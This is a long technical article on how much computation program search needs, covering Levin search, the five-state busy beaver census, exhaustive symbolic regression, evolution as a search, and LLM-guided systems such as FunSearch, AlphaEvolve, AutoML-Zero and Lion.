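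Random search finds a working program more easily than a book of the same length, because programs can contain text that has no effect. Suppose a 100-bit program works and the interpreter ignores anything after it. One in 2¹⁰⁰ of all 8,000-bit strings begins with this program, so sampling 8,000-bit strings takes about 2¹⁰⁰ trials rather than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. In general, if no program in the encoding is the beginning of another, the share of successes is the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p that pass, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. Together, 1,024 unrelated solutions of 110 bits contribute as much to this sum as one solution of 100 bits, so if all of them exist, the expected number of trials is half what it would be with the 100-bit solution alone.

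For a search among 1,000-byte programs to need only 2¹⁰⁰ trials, 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ of those programs would have to succeed. In effect, 7,900 of the 8,000 bits would have to be free to vary. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for programs that learn as well as a person does. The length of the shortest known solution gives only an upper bound on the amount of searching needed, because there may be a great many other solutions nobody has thought of. Levin's bound is also loose because many programs stop before using up their share of the time, as *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) mentions.

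Wrong programs can pass a test by luck, which inflates the apparent share of successes. If wrong programs answered 20 yes-or-no questions as if at random, about one in a million would get them all right. Among 2⁵⁰ programs, about a billion would pass this way. To make even one lucky pass unlikely, the test needs more yes-or-no questions than the program has bits, so longer programs need longer tests.

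Searching takes even more computation when tasks involve chance, because the same program can do well on one run and badly on the next. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* adapts Levin search to this case. If a quadrillion worthless game players each won half their games on average, each would have to play roughly 2,000 games before it became unlikely that any of them would win 60 per cent by luck. A sensible search would drop most of them after a few games, but it would still have to run every one.

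### A complete census of five-state machines

An online collaboration called bbchallenge has examined every Turing machine with five states. A Turing machine follows a table of instructions as it moves along a tape of zeros and ones. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is to find the most steps an n-state machine can take on a blank tape and still halt. In 2024 bbchallenge proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

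A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, one for each combination of a state and the symbol under the head. An entry is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or an instruction that specifies which of two symbols to write, which of two directions to move in and which of five states to enter. There are 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 possible instructions, so each entry has 21 options including the blank. That gives 21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables, so it takes about 44 bits to specify one.

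The proof examines only 181,385,789 of them. It begins with an empty table and fills in an entry only when a running machine reaches it. Each way of filling that entry starts a new branch. If the first instruction moves the machine right and keeps it in the same state, the machine will move right forever on a blank tape and never use the other nine entries. Examining this one machine therefore covers all 21⁹ tables, about 794 billion, that begin with the same instruction. The method also treats machines as identical if they differ only in the names of their states, or if one is the mirror image of the other.

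| States | Possible tables | Machines to examine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 61 | 107-fold |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 5,417 | 891-fold |
| 4 | 7.0 billion | 858,909 | 8,121-fold |
| 5 | 16.7 trillion | 181,385,789 | 91,958-fold |
| 6 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | about 33 billion | about 1.8 million-fold |

Pruning saves more with each additional state, but there are still about 180 times as many machines to examine with six states as with five.

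Of the five-state machines examined, 133,005,895 never halt. A program that detects simple loops proved this for 95 per cent of them, and other automatic methods proved it for nearly all the rest. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. The final version of the full proof runs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, so computing time was a small part of the effort. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine in 1989 with a run of about ten days, but it took another 35 years to prove that no other machine does better.

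Someone looking for a useful program doesn't have to settle every such case and can set a time limit instead, but every program that never halts still runs until that limit. In 2022 the bbchallenge project ran a version of the search that stopped each machine after 47,176,870 steps. It left 88,664,064 machines still running, so it used about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps on machines that would never halt.

### Exhaustive search for formulas

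Astronomers have used complete searches to find formulas that fit their data, a task called symbolic regression. Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, but Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generate every formula up to a given size. They write each formula as a tree and measure its size by counting the nodes, which are its operators, variables and adjustable constants. A straight line, θ₀x + θ₁, has five nodes.

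Bartlett and colleagues put the naive number of candidates at about 168 million for eight building blocks and up to ten nodes. This figure looks low, since eight symbols in ten positions would give about a billion strings. Only 5.2 million of the candidates are valid formulas, because a plus sign, for example, needs something on either side of it. Many of those are duplicates. For example, θ₀x and x/θ₀ describe the same set of curves, because the computer is free to choose the constant. Removing the detectable duplicates left 134,234 formulas, of which 119,861 contained constants to fit.

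Generating the formulas and finding the duplicates took 46 minutes on 196 cores, or about 150 core-hours. With k building blocks and formulas of c nodes, this time grows roughly as (1.5k)^c, so with eight building blocks each additional node multiplies it by about 12. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, estimates that a complete run with ten nodes, including the fitting, takes about 200 CPU-hours. He expects that even far greater computing resources would allow only about one more node. Fitting is easy to divide among processors, but removing duplicates means comparing formulas with one another, which is harder to divide and takes a lot of memory. *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026) starts with three nodes and increases the number until the computation becomes too demanding.

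Ten nodes with eight options each come to 30 bits, not counting the fitted constants. Up to that size, an exhaustive search can beat much cleverer methods. Bartlett and colleagues tried theirs on a benchmark of 100,000 points generated by an unknown formula, and it found the bell curve of the normal distribution in a form with seven nodes. Four established programs missed it, including two that had ten hours on 24 cores. Desmond also reports that a fifth program, Operon, found the curve in a needlessly complicated form with 11 nodes.

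More computing power wouldn't always lead to a better formula. Bartlett and colleagues also searched for a formula to fit 32 measurements of how fast the universe has expanded, and ranked the results by description length. The best formula had five nodes, and the standard equation of cosmology ranked 39th because its extra terms added more bits than they saved on so few measurements. In data simulated from the standard equation, that equation ranked first only with about a thousand measurements of similar precision. For small datasets, the best formula by this criterion may therefore be short enough for an exhaustive search to find.

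### Evolution as a search that succeeded

Natural selection found the human genome, which has about 6 billion bits, so some search has succeeded at lengths far beyond the reach of any exhaustive method. One can estimate how much computation natural selection used by multiplying the number of animals alive at a time, the operations each nervous system performs per second, and the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared. For example, 10²¹ tiny animals at 10,000 operations per second for a billion years would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines made a similar calculation and got about 10⁴¹. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about three million billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

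Every factor in such an estimate is very uncertain. The estimate also omits the possibly enormous amount of computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. But it may still be much higher than engineers would need, because they could select directly for intelligence, which natural selection did not do.

10⁴¹ operations is only about 2¹³⁶. Even if each operation had tested a complete genome, which is a very generous assumption, blind search could have covered every genome of only 136 bits, or 17 bytes. Evolution must have had a much easier task than finding one particular text of 6 billion bits, because many different genomes work and selection builds on partial successes. An animal with a slightly better eye, for example, is more likely to survive and pass it on, and later changes can improve it further. The estimate therefore applies to a search with feedback and can't be used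 to predict how much computation a search without feedback would need.

Evolution's success is also hard to use as evidence, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to observe the result. Its inhabitants would see that evolution succeeded whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or, in a large enough universe, on one in 10²⁰. In the second case, a fair estimate of the computation needed would have to include the planets where evolution failed, which would raise it from 10⁴¹ operations per planet to 10⁶¹ per success.

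Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this objection in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). It doesn't apply to the evidence from abilities that evolved separately in animals such as crows and octopuses. Human existence didn't depend on those animals becoming clever, so their problem-solving suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence are not extraordinarily unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the later steps that only our own ancestors took.

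In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark conjectures that finding a highly intelligent program takes time exponential in the program's length. One of his reasons is that a general problem solver resembles a method for solving NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose answers are quick to check. Evolution's success looks like a counterexample, but Squark attributes it to luck and appeals to the observer-selection effect, since intelligent observers can only find themselves where evolution succeeded.

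This explanation predicts that if intelligence required a few extremely unlikely steps, all of which had to happen while the Earth was habitable, they should be spread fairly evenly over that period. Squark expects trees to die out 0.6 billion years from now, so a last step within the past few million years seems too close to the rapid development of human intelligence to be a coincidence. He suggests that a hard part of intelligence appeared by luck in an ape-like ancestor, and that ordinary selection then quickly improved an easy part. An ability of the easy kind that evolved just before the lucky step would count against this account. The best candidate he can think of is hands, but he dates them to 100 million years ago, which he considers early enough. This is weak support, because it comes from one planet and he chose the division to fit that planet's history. He later called his treatment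 of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified".

Commenters on the post raise further objections. One argues that exponential growth in search cost doesn't show that the program length needed for human-level ability is out of reach. Another points out that a designer wants any program that works, while Squark's comparison concerns the best or shortest one. A third argues that brute force is the best method only if failed attempts give no information about where to look next, and that in real problems they nearly always do.

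## Ways of making program search cheaper

In a blind search, each additional bit of program length doubles the work, because a failed candidate provides no information about what to try next. The search takes less work if the evaluator gives partial credit to unfinished programs, the language can express useful programs in a few symbols, or the proposer has already learned what working code looks like. Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the problem, and where that assumption fails, the work again grows exponentially with program length.

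### Partial credit and genetic programming

Suppose a working program consists of ten pieces of 10 bits each. If only the complete program scores, a blind search needs about 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the score rises with each correct piece, the search can find the first piece in about 2¹⁰ trials, keep it and move on to the second. Finding all ten pieces takes about 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 trials.

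This works only if each piece raises the score by itself. If two pieces help only when both are present, the search has to find 20 bits at once. That takes about a million trials, over a hundred times as many as the other eight pieces together. The number of trials therefore depends far more on the most bits the search must find before the score rises than on the total length of the program.

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, relies on giving programs credit for partial solutions. It starts with a pool of random programs, scores them and generates more new programs from the ones that score higher. It drops low-scoring programs and keeps partial successes. Mutation replaces part of a program with new random code. Crossover swaps parts between two programs, which can combine solutions to different halves of the problem.

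This method fails when partly correct programs score no higher than other wrong programs. Suppose the task is to say whether five particular positions in a 20-bit string contain an odd number of ones. A program that checks only four of the five positions is right on exactly half of all strings, and so is a program that checks any other wrong set of positions. Selection therefore cannot favor programs that are closer to the answer, and the search has to try the 15,504 possible sets of five with little or no guidance.

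Search is also harder when the score is rugged, meaning that small edits have large and erratic effects. For example, reversing one comparison in a sorting program makes every list come out backwards, so a program can score zero even when one edit would make it perfect. A mediocre program may also be a local maximum, where no small edit improves its score. A search that reaches one has to accept a worse program or start again somewhere else. Larger pools and random restarts help, but they require more trials.

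### Languages, types and libraries

Karel the Robot is a small teaching language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) generates Karel programs from a grammar that gives each rule a probability. One short program tells the robot to pick up a marker and move if there is a marker where it stands. The probability of generating this program is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, about one in 139,000, which corresponds to 17 bits. Written as text, the same program has 59 characters, which take 413 bits at seven bits each.

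The search takes less computation partly because it excludes strings that aren't valid programs, and partly because the language's designers included a built-in test for markers and left out everything a grid robot doesn't need. Using a domain-specific language therefore means assuming that its designers knew roughly what the solutions would look like. For instance, this version of Karel has no variables, so no search can find a program that stores a number for later use.

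Types, which specify what kind of data each building block accepts and returns, rule out more candidates. If a program has ten positions and twelve possible building blocks for each, but only three fit at each position, the number of candidates falls from about 62 billion to 59,049. That number still triples with every additional position, so growth is slower but still exponential. HOUDINI, a system in Chaudhuri's survey, uses types to prune its search, then trains the numerical parameters of each complete program by gradient descent.

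DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, extends its own language as it solves problems. It repeats three phases:

1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of problems. A neural network estimates which functions each problem is likely to need, and the search tries the most probable programs first.
2. In the first sleep phase, called abstraction, it looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, including fragments that become visible only after rewriting a program in an equivalent form. It adds a fragment to its library as a new function if that shortens the library and the solutions taken together, as in minimum description length.
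3. In the second sleep phase, called dreaming, it trains the neural network by gradient descent. The training examples are problems it has already solved and "dreams", which are random programs from the current library together with the outputs they produce.

Chaudhuri shows a library that DreamCoder built from physics equations. DreamCoder started with basic operations on numbers and lists, and added functions for vector addition, the dot product and the inverse square. In the original language, a dot product takes eleven symbols, not counting the headers of its inner functions. If each symbol is one of 16 options, that is 44 bits. In a library that has grown to 32 options, calling the dot product on two vectors takes three symbols of five bits each. That is 29 fewer bits, which makes a blind search about 540 million times shorter.

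However, every other symbol now takes five bits instead of four. In a program with 30 other symbols, the larger library would add slightly more bits than it saved. DreamCoder's network reduces this problem by giving irrelevant functions a low probability. A library also helps only if solutions to later problems reuse parts of earlier solutions, and the system must solve some problems without a library before it can build one.

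Later systems improved individual phases. Stitch finds reusable fragments much faster than DreamCoder. LILO combines Stitch with a language model that writes candidate solutions and gives the library's functions readable names. LaSR, which Chaudhuri also covers, has a language model describe in ordinary words what the best programs have in common and uses these descriptions to guide an evolutionary search for formulas.

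### Searching a learned space of programs

Another approach tries to make the score less rugged by changing which programs count as neighbours. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents LEAPS, which represents each program as a point in a continuous space. The researchers generated 50,000 random Karel programs, averaging about 18 tokens (words and symbols of the language). They used 35,000 of these to train an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into a program. The training rewards the pair for reproducing both the program's text and the robot's behaviour, so that programs that behave alike end up close together.

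To solve a new task, LEAPS samples points in this space, decodes them into programs and runs them. It then shifts its sampling towards the points whose programs received the most reward, and repeats.

Carvalho and colleagues tested whether the learned space was easier to search than the program text. They searched the program text with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. It starts from a random program and generates 250 variants, each replacing one part of the program with new code from the grammar. It moves to a variant that scores higher, or restarts from a new random program if none does. Each run was limited to a million program evaluations. The table gives average rewards for five of the ten tasks, with 1 as the maximum. HPRL is a successor to LEAPS. Carvalho and colleagues added the beam search to give the learned space a stronger search method.

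| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search in the learned space | Hill climbing on program text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanHouse | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing on the text matched or beat the other methods on all ten tasks. In DoorKey, the robot earns half the reward for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and the other half for reaching a goal behind it. All three searches in the learned space got stuck at a reward of 0.5, although Carvalho and colleagues confirmed that the space contains better programs. Hill climbing can escape a local maximum only by restarting. Few of its starts got past 0.5 on this task, so it needed enough budget for many attempts to succeed.

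Editing the text was also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per variant compared with 29 for the learned space, and it needed no training. These results come from programs of at most 45 symbols on small grids, so a learned space might still help with longer ones. But they show that placing similar programs near each other doesn't by itself make good programs easier to find.

### The proposer's chance of success

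If a proposer writes a working program with probability q on each independent attempt, the expected number of attempts needed to find one is 1/q. The chance of having found a working program is about 63 per cent after 1/q attempts and 95 per cent after about 3/q. The proposer matters so much because q depends on the probability the proposer assigns to every token in the program.

If a proposer picks each symbol at random from a language with 50 symbols, each token takes log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits, so a 200-token program takes about 1,129 bits. A proposer that has learned the patterns of working code might give each correct token a probability of about 93 per cent, which is 0.1 bit per token. The same program then takes 20 bits, or about a million samples.

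| Bits per token | Bits for 200 tokens | Expected samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5.64 (uniform) | 1,129 | 6 × 10³³⁹ |
| 1 | 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.2 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.05 million |

The expected number of attempts still grows exponentially with the program's length. At 0.1 bit per token, finding a 2,000-token program takes about 2^200 attempts, which is infeasible without partial credit. This calculation is for one particular program, and the search is shorter if many others also work.

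Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this kind of sampling without evolution. They gave a language model labelled examples, had it write candidate programs, ran them and kept the one with the fewest errors on held-out validation examples. With 200 labelled examples, the method often recovered the exact rule, including rules for parity and prime numbers. The method depends on the solution resembling code the model was trained on, or at least being something the model can assemble from familiar parts.

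### FunSearch

FunSearch uses a trained proposer and gives partial credit to the programs it writes. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line in an n-dimensional grid, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around at the edges. A person supplies the evaluator and a skeleton program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns the priorities, which initially gives every point the same value.

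The loop has five steps:

1. The system picks two earlier priority functions from a database. It favours high scores and, among programs with identical scores, shorter ones.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the empty header of a third version.
3. A language model writes the body of the third version. The researchers used Codey, a fast model that Google had trained on code.
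4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards programs that crash, exceed the time limit or break the rules, and scores the others by the size of the sets they build.
5. Valid programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

The database is split into "islands" that evolve independently, to keep the whole search from getting stuck at one local maximum. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

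In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any that mathematicians had found. The priority function used to build the set is short, while the researchers put the number of possible sets at about 3¹⁶⁰⁰. Only four of 140 runs succeeded. The results took on the order of a million samples. If each run took that many, one success required about 35 million samples on average, which makes log₂(1/q) about 25 bits.

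The researchers also used what they read in one program to narrow a later search. The program was for constructing admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. They noticed that it sorted the twelve coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set it produced unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller. The new search found a program of a few lines that generates a set of 237,984 vectors, which raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

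FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. Best fit, a standard rule, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The evolved rules do this only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while an evolved rule used 0.03 per cent more.

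Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that measures degrees of success, and a skeleton that isolates the part to evolve. It is suitable for satisfying as many of a list of logical conditions as possible, because the evaluator can count the conditions met, but not for proving theorems, because nobody knows how to give a useful score to an unfinished proof.

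### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) follows the same loop with stronger models and larger programs. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change. In each round, the system builds a prompt from a parent program, other good programs, their scores and any background the user supplies. One of two Gemini models then proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. The faster model supplies many ideas, and the slower one occasionally supplies better ones. Evaluators test each new program on easy cases first, and on harder ones only if the early results are promising.

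| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples | millions | thousands can be enough |
| Time for one evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel |
| Language models | small; larger ones gave no benefit | the strongest available |

A search that needs fewer samples can still take a lot of compute. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. At that rate, evaluating 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 compute-hours.

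The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't extend recursively to larger matrices. To find the new method, AlphaEvolve took a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent and changed it through 15 mutations. The changes added random noise and a penalty for numbers that aren't close to integers or half-integers.

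On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It usually evolved a search program that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. A final construction could come from several such programs run in sequence, each specialised for a different stage. Such results are harder to describe as one short program than FunSearch's cap set.

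A result from Google's data centres is much more compact. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines, gives each suitable machine a score. If a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the evolved score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule gives higher scores to machines on which the job would use the same share of both resources. A job that would take 20 per cent of each scores −2.4, while one that would take 10 per cent of the processor and 40 per cent of the memory scores −4.75. The function is seven lines long. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle because a machine had run out of memory or processor time.

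### Successors and simpler baselines

Several groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve follows the original design closely. ShinkaEvolve rejects proposals that resemble earlier ones and learns which language model to use. GEPA has a model write lessons from earlier attempts in ordinary language, and EvoX changes its search strategy during a run. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and beating OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with equal budgets.

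Such comparisons may reveal little about the evolutionary machinery. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. The simpler of the two sampled programs from a language model and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model earlier programs chosen at random from those that had run successfully, regardless of score, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a much smaller budget. The evidence is limited because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

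Sampling may do so well because the generated programs often contain their own numerical optimisers. The graded score then guides the search inside each program, even if nothing selects between programs.

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did much worse on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers without evolution. A kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while neither of the simple methods got beyond 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. The difference in budgets accounts for some of this gap. So gradual improvement probably matters a great deal on some problems and very little on others.

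Reformulating the problem sometimes helped more than any choice of search method. For one problem in analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and all three search methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. All three runs with ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt, which includes expert advice on packing circles, found the best bound, compared with one of three runs with a minimal prompt.

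People supply these formulations and hints. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that telling the system about a relevant theorem could determine whether it made progress. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, scientists and mathematicians spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Sample counts don't include this human work, though it may be what makes partial credit possible.

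*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four such agents, with 100 rounds each. On mathematical problems, the chain of edits from the first program to the best one typically had about six steps, so most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted.

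Much of the progress late in the mathematical runs came from adjusting numerical constants. The researchers took programs from the middle of these runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations each. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. On one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521 and a tuned intermediate program reached 0.886. A search that changes the structure of the code first and leaves the constants to an ordinary optimiser might therefore need far fewer samples from the language model.

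### Dependence on trained proposers

The proposers in FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors are neural networks trained by gradient descent on very large collections of human text and code, so program search that uses them is not a complete alternative to gradient training. The figure of 0.1 bit per token is possible only because the model has already been trained, and because human programmers wrote the code it learned from. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works better as the underlying language model improves, so advances in gradient training make this kind of search more efficient.

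Some systems continue gradient training during the search. Novikov and colleagues mention work by Surina and others that keeps training the language model by reinforcement learning while the programs evolve. Other searches, including AutoML-Zero and the one that found the Lion optimiser, use random mutations instead of a trained proposer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that designing a suitable set of mutations for such a search takes knowledge of the problem and its likely solutions.

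A trained proposer may also have seen the answer during training. When Singhal and colleagues asked for a rule that labels prime numbers, the model tried rules about digits and remainders and then wrote the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm. The search only had to find which known program fitted the examples. That may not matter to someone who wants a readable program, but a high q for a textbook algorithm is no evidence that q would be high for a program nobody has written, such as a compact learner with human-level ability.

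New records are better evidence, since a model can't have memorised a construction that nobody had found. Romera-Paredes and colleagues make this argument for the cap sets. Gideoni and colleagues note that their models' training data ended in January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared. In both cases, a model may still have combined familiar techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians also do.

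A person can check the final program and run it without the proposer, whatever the proposer remembered. To verify a 512-point cap set, a computer goes through all 130,816 pairs of points, works out the third point that would complete each line and confirms that it isn't in the set. The Borg function scores a machine without a neural network. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a result in mathematics or theoretical computer science needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it.

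Checking is less conclusive when the evaluator covers only a sample of the situations in which the program will run. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for programming contests on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, meaning that their gains didn't carry over to the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though their public score had risen.

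## Learning rules found by search

A learner is a more promising target for program search than a code policy or a world model, because it can get its knowledge from data instead of having it written into the program. Programs such as *microgpt* also show that a working learner can be short enough for a person to read.

The drawback is that scoring a learning rule takes a lot of compute, because the evaluator has to train a model with it and then measure the result on new data. Researchers therefore score candidates on training runs far smaller than the ones they care about, and a rule that does best on small runs may lose its advantage on large ones.

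### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searches for a complete learning algorithm, starting from an empty program. Each candidate consists of three functions. Setup runs once and fills in starting values, Predict reads an example and outputs a guess, and Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. The memory is a small set of numbered slots, with 8 for single numbers, 14 for vectors and 3 for matrices in the main experiments. Each instruction applies one operation to some slots and stores the result in another.

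The 65 operations come from the school mathematics taught before calculus. They cover arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors, matrices, averages and random numbers. None of them calculates a gradient, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to calculate gradients with its own instructions.

The search keeps a pool of programs and repeats four steps:

1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the most accurate one.
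3. Usually, mutate the copy by inserting or deleting an instruction, changing one argument, or replacing a whole function with random code.
4. Score the copy and add it to the pool.

The tests were tiny. Most required a program to distinguish between two of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, after a random projection had reduced each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. One processor core could score 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, partly because the software detected programs that behaved identically and stopped evaluating weak ones early.

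Programs that learned well were rare even on easier problems. For fitting a linear formula with eight inputs, random search found one acceptable program in 10 million, even though the search allowed only the necessary operations and a fixed number of instructions. Evolution was five times more efficient. On the hardest task in this comparison, about one program in 10¹² was acceptable. Real and Liang (2020) wrote in a blog post about the project that evolution can be up to tens of thousands of times more efficient than random search when acceptable programs are this rare.

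Real and colleagues then labelled the data with small neural networks that had random weights. With a single network, the search produced a program that contained that network's weights as constants. No set of constants could fit every network when the test used up to 100 with different weights, and the search then produced a program that learns the weights. A test with enough variety therefore favours programs that learn over programs that store one answer.

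The program that learns the weights has three instructions in Predict and eight in Learn. Write x for the input, y for the correct answer, W for the matrix of first-layer weights and v for the list of second-layer weights. The program then does the following:

1. Compute h = Wx.
2. Set the negative entries of h to zero and call the result a.
3. Predict p = a · v.
4. For each entry i, set dᵢ = 4.1 × (y − p) if hᵢ is positive, and dᵢ = 0 otherwise.
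5. Add dᵢ × vᵢ × xⱼ to each weight Wᵢⱼ.
6. Add dᵢ to each weight vᵢ.

Steps 4 and 5 are backpropagation, the standard method for calculating slopes in a network. They change W in exactly the direction that reduces the squared error, with a learning rate of 4.1 setting the size of each change. Step 6 only approximates gradient descent. Exact gradient descent would multiply dᵢ by aᵢ, so that more active units changed more, but the evolved program changes all active units by the same amount.

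Writing down the 11 instructions takes about 107 bits, given the operations and memory slots allowed in this experiment. A blind search would need fewer than 2¹⁰⁷ trials, because many programs that differ only in which slots they use would work equally well. But the experiment's 1,000 processes could score at most about 2⁴² programs in five days, and random search found no solution.

The main experiments removed most of these restrictions. They began with empty programs, allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn, and ran on 10,000 cores for five days. On pairs of classes that the search had not used, the resulting program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers tuned the constants of the best program for full-size images and gave the baselines as much computation as the search and tuning had taken.

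| Two-class test | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The best program adds random noise to the input, multiplies two noisy copies of it through a weight matrix, scales every gradient to length one, and predicts with the sum of all the weight matrices it had during training. Removing the sum lowered accuracy by 4.11 per cent, more than removing any other technique. Researchers already knew all of these techniques or similar ones. The search could not have found a modern image classifier, because its language has no practical way to express convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole picture.

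Further runs started from a working neural network and adapted it to the test conditions. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, compared with none of 30 with 800 examples. With 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 with 100 passes.

Some of the adaptations were accidental. One program calculated its learning rate from the length of a vector, which happened to give a good value on the small tasks but a bad one on larger inputs. The researchers had to read the code to find such lines and replace them with constants by hand. Real and Liang called the work preliminary and said that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

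### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) kept the human-designed network and searched only for a better optimiser, the part of a learner that turns slopes into changes to the weights. The search started from AdamW, the usual choice for language models. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the slope and another, v, of the squared slope. It moves the weight in proportion to m / √v, so steps are smaller where slopes are erratic. It also shrinks the weight slightly towards zero.

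Each candidate program is a list of statements built from 45 mathematical functions. Its inputs are the weight, the slope, the learning rate and two stored variables. AdamW takes nine statements in this language. The researchers' rough formula gives about 8 × 10³² possible programs of that length, assuming ten variables and two arguments per statement and not counting constants. They tried two million random programs on a test that took little compute, and the best was still much worse than AdamW.

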